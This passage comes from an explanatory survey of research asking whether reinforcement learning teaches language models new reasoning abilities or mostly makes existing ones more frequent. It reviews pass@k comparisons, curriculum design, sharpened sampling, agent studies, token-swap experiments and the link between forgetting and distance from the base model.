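Zhang and colleagues also pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations didn't help, because the model almost never solved them and the reward stayed flat. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could sometimes solve, improved its results on problems with 15 to 20 operations when it had 128 attempts at each. No amount of reinforcement learning improved its results with 128 attempts on problems with 2 to 10 operations, because it already solved nearly all of them.

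Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on the first try but solves within many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

### When a model knows every part

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether a model that has mastered every part of a solution can learn to combine them. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem requires two to four operations and uses both kinds.

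Qu gave three small language models different amounts of supervised practice and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning, with the "after" figures averaged over three runs. "Mixed examples" are worked examples that use both operations.

| Practice before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
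|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations, no mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both operations, 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

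The fourth row is the most informative. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved a single test problem in 9,600 attempts, and only Gemma learned anything from reinforcement learning. Qu later examined Gemma's records and found that, despite failing every test problem, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes may have been enough to start learning.

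Qu sorts cases like these into three regimes. In the amplification regime, the model can do the parts of a task and sometimes produces whole solutions, so reinforcement learning can make those solutions more frequent. In the composition-limited regime, it can do the parts but almost never produces a whole solution, so it may need worked examples, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps. In the acquisition-limited regime, it cannot do some of the parts, and further supervised training has to teach them first.

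This helps to explain why Yuan's model learned to combine functions while two of Qu's did not. Yuan's base model already solved many of the two-function training problems, so it was in the amplification regime on the problems that earned rewards. Only the deeper test problems were composition-limited, and it generalised to those. Qu's two models were composition-limited on the training problems themselves and had nothing to generalise from. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained on a mixture in which 60% of the problems were at difficulty 1, where the base model solved half of a test set within 64 attempts. Zhang's model with no school problems in its pretraining was acquisition-limited on those problems, and a model that had seen only short zoo problems was composition-limited on long ones.

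The regimes depend on the training run as well as the model. With the switch at one in 232 decisions, the key-and-hammer models were composition-limited at the usual budget, but with eight times as many attempts, most runs had enough successes to amplify. Qu accepts that the boundary depends on the number of attempts and offers no principled way to set it. The count of successful groups is more useful here because it gives the odds that a particular run will work.

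Testing the parts may add less than the scheme suggests. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that testing them improves predictions once success on whole solutions is known. In the third row of the table, the models scored almost zero on the second operation when tested on it alone, but they used it correctly in some whole solutions, and reinforcement learning made those solutions much more common. Testing only the separate operations would have led to the wrong conclusion that the models lacked an essential skill.

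### How far toy models carry

The need for early successes should hold for larger models too, because it comes from how GRPO compares attempts within a group, not from the network's size.

The numbers carry over to other settings much less well. In the key-and-hammer game, model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million weights, but other changes to the training method moved the threshold of 35 groups. A formula fitted to some of the methods failed to predict others outside the range it had covered. Qu's Gemma model may have needed fewer successes. It would have had about six if training had gone through its 2,000 problems once in groups of 64.

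Toy problems may also exaggerate how suddenly a skill appears. The nine rules of the game share one pattern, so a model that learns the pattern can apply it to all nine. A mathematics benchmark draws on many skills that overlap only partly, and training may improve some but not others.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried their game on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with ordinary pretraining. On single decisions it behaved roughly as expected, switching after one failure 95% of the time when its original preference for the usual tool was weak and 74% of the time when that preference was strong. But it won only 60% of games with unchanged obstacles, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they couldn't use the model to test the count.

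Applying the count to a large model before training would also take a lot of computation. In the game, a program can list the few permitted actions and compute the probability of a rare one exactly, but free text would require estimating that probability by sampling. If a solution appears once in 100,000 attempts, a reasonable estimate takes several hundred thousand attempts at that problem alone, which is more than a standard training run in the game.

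## Comparing reasoning models with their base models by repeated sampling

Researchers who study published language models usually can't control or inspect what went into pretraining, so many of them sample a reasoning model and its base model hundreds of times on the same problems. Problems that only the reasoning model solves suggest that the additional training created a new capability, while a base model that catches up with enough attempts suggests that the training elicited a capability it already had. Yue and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of this kind, and much of the later work responds to it.

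### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the trained versions came from GRPO training on mathematics, with a reward only for correct answers. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024, 30 problems from a difficult American competition. Yue and colleagues also tested models trained on programming and others trained on mathematics problems with images.

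Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The temperature was 0.6, a setting that favours likely tokens but doesn't always choose the most likely one. For most mathematics benchmarks, the researchers drew either 128 or 1,024 answers to each problem. The base and trained models received the same prompts, which contained no worked examples, so the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

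With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. But the base models improved faster as the number of attempts grew, and they overtook the trained models after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model overtook a trained model that had started nearly 30 points ahead. The programming and image problems showed the same pattern.

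Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of 821 new problems that the model solved at each stage.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. Five other algorithms in the same setting scored between 67.0% and 69.7% with 256 attempts, and three scored slightly higher than the base model.

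These runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the decline. Adding one with a weight of 0.001 left accuracy on one attempt about the same but made the score at 128 attempts much lower. Such a light penalty hardly restricts the best policy, so that drop probably came from how training ran.

The trained models solved few problems that their base models had missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

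### Hand checks, likelihoods and a stronger teacher

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the successful answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. At least one answer contained sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess without working them out. Among the rarely solved problems that remained, the base model had a sound solution to five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had a sound solution to four of six.

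Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 means that the base model gave the tokens a probability of 1/2 on (geometric) average. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers. They conclude that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning.

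This evidence is weaker than the sampling results because it comes from only two problems and because perplexity, a per-token average, is a poor guide to how often the base model would complete a whole solution. For example, a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of only 1.2 has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁹.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So a network of this size can gain abilities that its base model doesn't show, and repeated sampling can detect them. But this doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't create abilities, because DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

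### Lucky guesses

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such lucky guesses make base models look better than they are. The paper's alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought leading to it are correct.

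Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Another language model, with 8 billion weights, checked each piece of reasoning several times. The base model caught up when only the final answer had to be correct. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts, and its scores remained high even when every check had to approve the reasoning. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. They think this is because the training problems all had whole-number answers and included no physics.

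Guessing therefore accounts for some of the base model's late gains on AIME. It can't explain why the curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests. The hand checks also found sound reasoning behind most rare successes, though they covered few problems. The stricter measure is also biased, because it requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate. A base model that solves a problem soundly but skips steps may fail it.

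Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO can favour sound reasoning when the reward depends only on the final answer, if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%, and a fifth of a model's attempts are sound. In a large group, sound attempts get an average advantage of about +1.5 and flawed ones about −0.4, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The theorem describes elicitation, because the model must already produce some sound attempts.

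### Longer training and better-chosen problems

Another objection is that earlier experiments may have stayed within a single subject and ended before real exploration could begin. Wen and colleagues attribute this suspicion to Liu, Diao and colleagues, who argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *ProRL* reports new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reports gains at up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

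More training isn't enough by itself. In Yue and colleagues' run, tripling the training steps on the same 2,000 problems lowered the score at 256 attempts by more than 4 points. Later results suggest that the choice of problems matters. *CurveRL* (2026) changes how much each problem counts during training. Two Qwen3 models trained this way, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, beat their base models in nine of ten comparisons at up to 1,024 attempts, while models trained with ordinary GRPO fell below their base models to varying degrees. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) focuses training on problems at the edge of what a model can solve. Its models solved some problems that their base models had missed in 256 attempts, whereas ordinary RLVR brought limited gains and sometimes losses. Both results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding, in small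 models, that problems near the edge of a model's ability are the most useful to practise.

### Chaining attempts within one answer

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept that reinforcement learning often only sharpens what the base model does. They expect this when answers are short, problems are narrow and the reward only distinguishes right from wrong. They describe a "rich-gets-richer" effect, in which training makes the model produce a successful answer more often and so earn more reward for it, while alternatives become less likely.

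But they think training can also teach a model to chain skills together. Many models are better at checking an answer than at finding one. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding the right answer on each try and always recognises it. It then succeeds 49% of the time with three tries and 89% with ten. Longer responses that contain more tries therefore earn more reward, so training makes them more common. The model may then solve harder problems when it is allowed to write even longer responses than in training.

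If a model learns to make ten tries within one answer, a pass@k comparison may not count this as a new ability, because the base model does roughly as well in ten separate attempts. But the long chain of tries may be far outside the base model's effective support. If the base model has a 10% chance of trying again after each failure, it will continue through nine failures about once in a billion times. Chaining can also help with problems that separate attempts wouldn't solve, because a later try can build on an earlier mistake.

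Setlur and Kumar also recommend rewarding progress at intermediate steps. In their earlier work, models trained this way solved many hard problems that a supervised model had missed in 256 attempts, while models rewarded only for final answers rarely did. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar reward on a single AIME problem, counting the integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward only for the final answer raised this to 10%, and training with partial credit for five key steps raised it to 92%.

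This result is elicitation, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Clay and colleagues instead present it as evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond what the base model solves in many attempts. They also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer until its success rate was 0%. With partial credit, this version learned to complete some of the steps but still never solved the problem. As in the ten-step example earlier, feedback on steps mainly affected what the model could find during training.

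### Absent or only rare

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1% on it. If a study tests hundreds of problems and then picks out the ones its base model missed, some will be problems where the base model was just unlucky. Fewer failed attempts are even weaker evidence that a model can't solve a problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples.

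The same caution applies to the problems that a trained model no longer solves. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and the other two 0.1% of the time. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 5% to 72%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model solves about 84.5% on average. The trained model can still solve the last two, but seeing this reliably would take about 3,000 attempts at each.

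A fall in pass@k can therefore mean that a model has become less varied without losing the relevant knowledge. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising a trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k at large k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost token-level variety explains part of the decline. The test doesn't show whether the model has forgotten some methods or just rarely starts them, because a higher temperature also adds random errors throughout the answer.

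The pattern is milder for factual recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on trivia questions before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models had a large lead with up to 64 attempts, but the lead narrowed as the number approached 256. The paper concludes that training mainly made facts the model already knew easier to recall. Chaudhry's counting experiment fits this too, since the base model matched the trained ones when it had 64 attempts.

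### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely answers more likely, a different way of sampling might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results. An answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses no reward, checker or training.

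Sharpening the distribution over whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model chooses between two openings. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same answer. The second has a probability of 60% and leads to either of two answers, each with an overall probability of 30%. Raising the openings' probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing lowers the first opening's probability to 16%, because it was the less probable opening. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers raises it to 61%, because that opening leads to the most probable answer.

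Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution with a standard statistical method, Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to choose between them. It sometimes keeps the less probable version, so the samples stay varied. After ten rounds, the model adds another block.

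The table compares accuracy on one attempt. MATH500 contains competition problems, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. The GRPO training used only mathematics.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
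| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the Qwen model on MATH500, low temperature alone produced two thirds of GRPO's gain, and sharpened sampling produced 87% of it. So most of that gain was available from the base model's probabilities. The results for Phi-3.5-mini are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely improved it at mathematics and made it worse at programming. Sharpened sampling also kept the outputs varied. On MATH500, it beat GRPO whenever the Qwen model had more than one attempt, and it matched the base model when the number of attempts was large.

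Similar scores don't prove that the two methods solve the same problems. Sharpening also amplifies the base model's errors. If a wrong answer starts out twice as probable as the right one, sharpening makes it 16 times as probable. A reward can correct this, but sharpening can't, because it uses only the base model's probabilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested sharpening on harder problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy stayed at 10.0%, the same as with ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025, it rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most likely token gave 13.3%. Sharpening also roughly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition.

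Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens. The multiple grows in proportion to answer length, reaching about 40 at their limit of 3,072 tokens. Their method needs this extra computation for every question, whereas reinforcement learning needs a large amount once, during training. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes the original sampler as too slow for practical use and presents a version that is 7 to 40 times faster, with similar or better accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons.

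### Agents that use tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more by interacting with an environment over many turns. Pretraining helps a model find sensible answers among an enormous number of possible texts, but it also keeps most attempts close to familiar patterns. A search result or an error message can give the model information it would never have produced by itself.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. The researchers trained one version with GRPO and another to imitate expert searches, using the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up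 to five rounds of searching where the tool was available.

| Type of problem | Base model | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On questions that require searches in sequence, GRPO slightly lowered the model's success rate on a single attempt, from 36.3% to 33.5%, but raised it over many attempts. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training gave the model abilities it previously lacked, however many attempts it was allowed.

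The results don't fully support that conclusion. Of the 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model didn't and failed one that the base model solved. If training had made no difference and six questions had changed by chance, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three problems and lost three, so a few changes are to be expected anyway. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't prove that the base model could never solve it. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because nine questions were solved only after GRPO and one only after imitation, although both versions had learned from the same questions.

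Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights to act over as many as 70 turns. The tasks included crossing a grid with hazards, correcting programs after seeing test results, calling software tools and querying databases. The trained models continued to outperform the base models as the number of attempts rose to 128. This was true for three training algorithms and on Terminal-Bench, a more realistic set of command-line tasks.

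The lead depended on how many turns the model had. The table shows the share of tasks that the larger model solved at least once in eight attempts, before and after GRPO.

| Task | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with hazards | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Correcting programs | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
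| Calling tools | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Querying databases | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Zhu and colleagues then put the smaller model and its base model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 43% of situations on the grid and 47% in programming, but it was better in about two thirds of situations that followed a deliberate error. After these errors, the trained model finished 51% of the grid tasks, compared with 39% for the base model. Training mainly improved the model's ability to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns.

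In the same study, the trained model's actions on Terminal-Bench had a surprisal of 12.2 nats per action under the base model, only slightly above the 10.3 nats for the base model's own actions. Over a whole successful run, though, the log ratio between the two models' probabilities added up to about 228 nats, so on a geometric average the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the base model to write those exact runs. The 228 nats cover the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the base model might complete the same tasks in other words. But the comparison illustrates how a run can consist of ordinary steps and still be one that the base model would almost never produce.

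### Reliability over long tasks

Suppose a task has 100 independent steps and a single mistake ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would have less than a 3% chance of completing it at least once in 1,024 attempts. A trained model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it in 37% of attempts. The trained model would therefore appear to have a new ability, although every step was already easy for the base model.

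Recovering from errors has the same effect. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of its steps but notices and corrects nine in ten, its effective reliability is 99%. This may help explain why the agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments improved at whole tasks even though their typical next action did not. But real steps are rarely independent, and a model that lacks one essential skill will fail at the same point every time, however reliable it becomes on the other 99 steps.

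A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can pick out the successful attempt and discard the rest. A model that solves a mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts can still help if a program can check the answers. This doesn't work for an agent that sends emails or changes a company's records, because it can't undo the 999 failed attempts.

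## What training changes in the text and in the network

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, but not how training changes the way it solves them. To study that, researchers compare the base and trained models token by token, insert one model's token choices into the other's answers, and look for changes inside the network.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained with GRPO on mathematics. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then gave both models the same unfinished answer and compared each model's most likely next token. When the tokens differed, the program inserted the trained model's token, and the base model continued from there. Otherwise, the base model sampled as usual.

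The program inserted only about 4% of the tokens, but this raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training. The insertions also affected what the base model wrote by itself, since its answers became nearly twice as long. Because the answers were long, 4% was still many tokens. Successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times contained an average of about 240 insertions that changed the text, three quarters of which were ordinary changes of wording.

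The table shows how much of the gain came from different parts of the procedure.

| How the answer was written | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, but using its own likeliest token where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token where the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

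Every answer with insertions began with "Alright", and that word alone produced about a third of the gain. The third row tests whether it was enough for the base model to sample less randomly at the points of disagreement. Less random sampling helped a little, but the trained model's choices helped much more.

The trained model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. To test whether pausing to reconsider makes a model more accurate, the researchers made the base model write "Wait" whenever it started a new section straight after a formula. Its accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model probably pauses when there is something to check, whereas a fixed rule also interrupts reasoning that was going well. Adding the word without changing the model isolates the word's effect, which a comparison of finished answers can't separate from the effect of whatever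 led the model to write it.

Borrowing tokens also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, the base model 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The combined system's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Training had therefore improved some of the model's choices, even though the trained model's pass@256 was no better than the base model's.

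Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, swapped tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it. On AIME 2024, inserting about 38 tokens per answer from the weaker trained version raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched that trained version. Inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained version's answers lowered its accuracy back to 8%. The stronger version scored about 45%, and the base model needed about 280 of its tokens per answer to match it. The swaps into the base model show that the trained model's choices at these tokens are enough to produce the gain, and the reverse swaps show that the trained model depends on them. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader, but the solutions still went wrong.

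### Two tokens at the start

The first tokens of a model's answer can affect the rest of it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that half of the correct answers from Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight model, began with a token made up of a full stop and two line breaks, compared with only 14% of the wrong answers. When they made the model start every answer with that token followed by "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning.

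The base model already used this opening 14% of the time, and a GRPO run raised that to 65%. A model that always used it would need to diverge from the base model by only about 2 nats. This is a clear case of elicitation, with a small change producing a large gain. On the AIME problems, an opening word produced only a third of the gain. This may be because harder problems require more good choices later on, but the models also differed.

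Longer answers don't explain the improvement, because some other openings led to answers that were twice as long but scored worse than answers with no fixed opening. The word's position also matters. In a separate test, "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave an accuracy of about 70%, but in later paragraphs it lowered accuracy from 38% to between 23% and 30%.

In the data for the last stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the artificially generated examples of reasoning start with "Okay", which could explain why starting an answer with that word helps. To test whether such an association is enough, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the stage on a smaller scale. Starting answers with "Chicken" gave an accuracy of 37.2% with the edited data, compared with 2.4% with the original data, so the examples can turn a word into a cue.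 But they aren't the only reason "Okay" helps. It worked just as well with the edited data, because the model had already learned to associate it with reasoning earlier in pretraining.

### How to reason, or when

A model may know how to check a calculation but rarely do it at the right time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate knowing how to use a reasoning step from knowing when to use it. They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, according to patterns of activity inside the network. A category might be checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes the model towards that kind of reasoning.

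The researchers then had the base model write answers while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the program used the reasoning model's activity to pick a category and steered the base model in the direction matching that category. The base model still generated the words. If this closes most of the gap between the models, the base model could already do most of the reasoning and mainly hadn't learned when to do it.

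For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the method closed an average of 76% of the gap while steering 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers, it closed only 11%. The fairest comparison is between two models built from Qwen2.5-32B that both score above 95% on MATH-500. Steering towards the one trained by reinforcement learning raised the base model's score from 61% to 82%, while steering towards the one trained by imitation raised it only to 66%.

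Control tests showed that the particular directions and categories matter. With random categories, the method closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two pairs tested, compared with 77% normally. With random directions, the base model did worse than with no steering.

But the 76% average includes small models and easy problems. For the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed only about half the gap on the two harder tests. Venhoff and colleagues also trained the directions to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the directions may contain some knowledge of how to reason. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could reflect a weakness of their method rather than new kinds of reasoning.

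Knowing when to do something can also be a large part of an ability. A medical student may be able to carry out every test in a hospital but not know which one a patient needs. The steered model gets this judgement from the reasoning model at every step, so its success doesn't show that the base model could make the same decisions alone.

### Attention heads and weights

An attention head is a part of the network that moves information between positions in the text. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that become important during training. They estimated how much each connection contributes to a model's output and kept only the strongest, which form a circuit. They call a head "emergent" if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not the base model's.

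When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned from worked examples, many emergent attention heads appeared and most of them stayed. GRPO produced only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways. In a Llama model, however, GRPO activated many more heads. They think this may be because the model was weaker at mathematics to begin with.

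Emergent heads already exist in the base network, and one that was just below the cut-off could enter the circuit after a small change. The circuits also depend on comparing typical openings from the base and reasoning models, so some of the heads may have more to do with phrases like "Okay, so I have" than with solving the problem.

Switching off or weakening emergent heads gave mixed results. In a small model trained by imitation, switching them off reduced the AIME 2024 score from nine problems out of 30 to eight. In a larger one, it raised the score from 12 to 16. For GRPO, the researchers halved the activity of some emergent heads in the base model. Its AIME score fell from four problems to one, but its accuracy on another mathematics test rose from 56% to 63%. These tests show that the heads affect the answers, but not that they form a mechanism for reasoning.

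The number of weights that change can also be misleading. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning changes relatively few weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced this to a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so small updates are lost to rounding. With a more precise format, the models performed just as well and the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

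### The nearest of several solutions

Many tasks have more than one successful policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to reach one whose outputs are close to the base model's, even with no KL penalty. Their main finding is about outputs rather than weights.

Suppose a network has to indicate whether a handwritten digit is even or odd by answering with any digit of the same parity. When shown an 8, the base network answers "8" 50% of the time, "6" 29%, "2" 1%, and odd digits 20%. Training on its own correct answers removes the odd digits and can keep the even digits in the same proportions to each other, which requires a divergence of 0.22 nats from the base network. Supervised training with the label "2" for every even digit would also make the network always correct, but the divergence would be 4.6 nats.

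Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting point. They assume that the model can represent such a policy and that the set of policies it can represent has a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. The proof doesn't cover how long training takes to find its first success.

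The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised training with reinforcement learning (GRPO, or a similar method for the robot), trying many settings of each, and tested the models on unrelated tasks the base models could already do. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

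To find out why, they used a small network and a digit task like the one above. Divergence from the base network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, it explained 71%. Both figures use a divergence that averages the log ratio over the base model's outputs, whereas a KL penalty averages it over the new policy's outputs. When they measured divergence the way the penalty does, it still explained 93% of the variation in the small network.

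A supervised control tested whether reinforcement learning itself protected old abilities. For each digit, the researchers calculated the correct set of labels that would move the network least, then trained a network on those labels. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning preserved old abilities about as well as reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far the final policy is from the base model.

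Unlike ordinary supervised training, GRPO also learns from wrong answers. In another comparison, reinforcement learning on only the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that learned from fixed examples of both right and wrong answers gave results closer to those of supervised training. The advantage therefore came from learning on the model's own outputs.

The nearest solution can still be far from the base model if that model almost never solves the problem. The language models in these experiments had at most 14 billion weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the link between divergence and forgetting holds for frontier models.

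### Small changes and new abilities

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) concludes from small changes like these that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model already contains and does not teach it new capabilities. In its tests, trained models preferred a different token from the base model at 1% to 4% of positions, and that token was almost always among the base model's five most likely. Inserting these tokens into the base model's answers reproduced the trained models' accuracy exactly. But both models always chose their most likely token in this test, so replacing every token they disagreed on recreates the trained model's text, and the result would have been much the same however much the model had learned.

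Akgül and colleagues also copied the effect of training into a set of added weights less than 0.5% the size of the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the added set still has about 20 million weights or more, which makes it larger than most of the networks that learned the key-and-hammer game.

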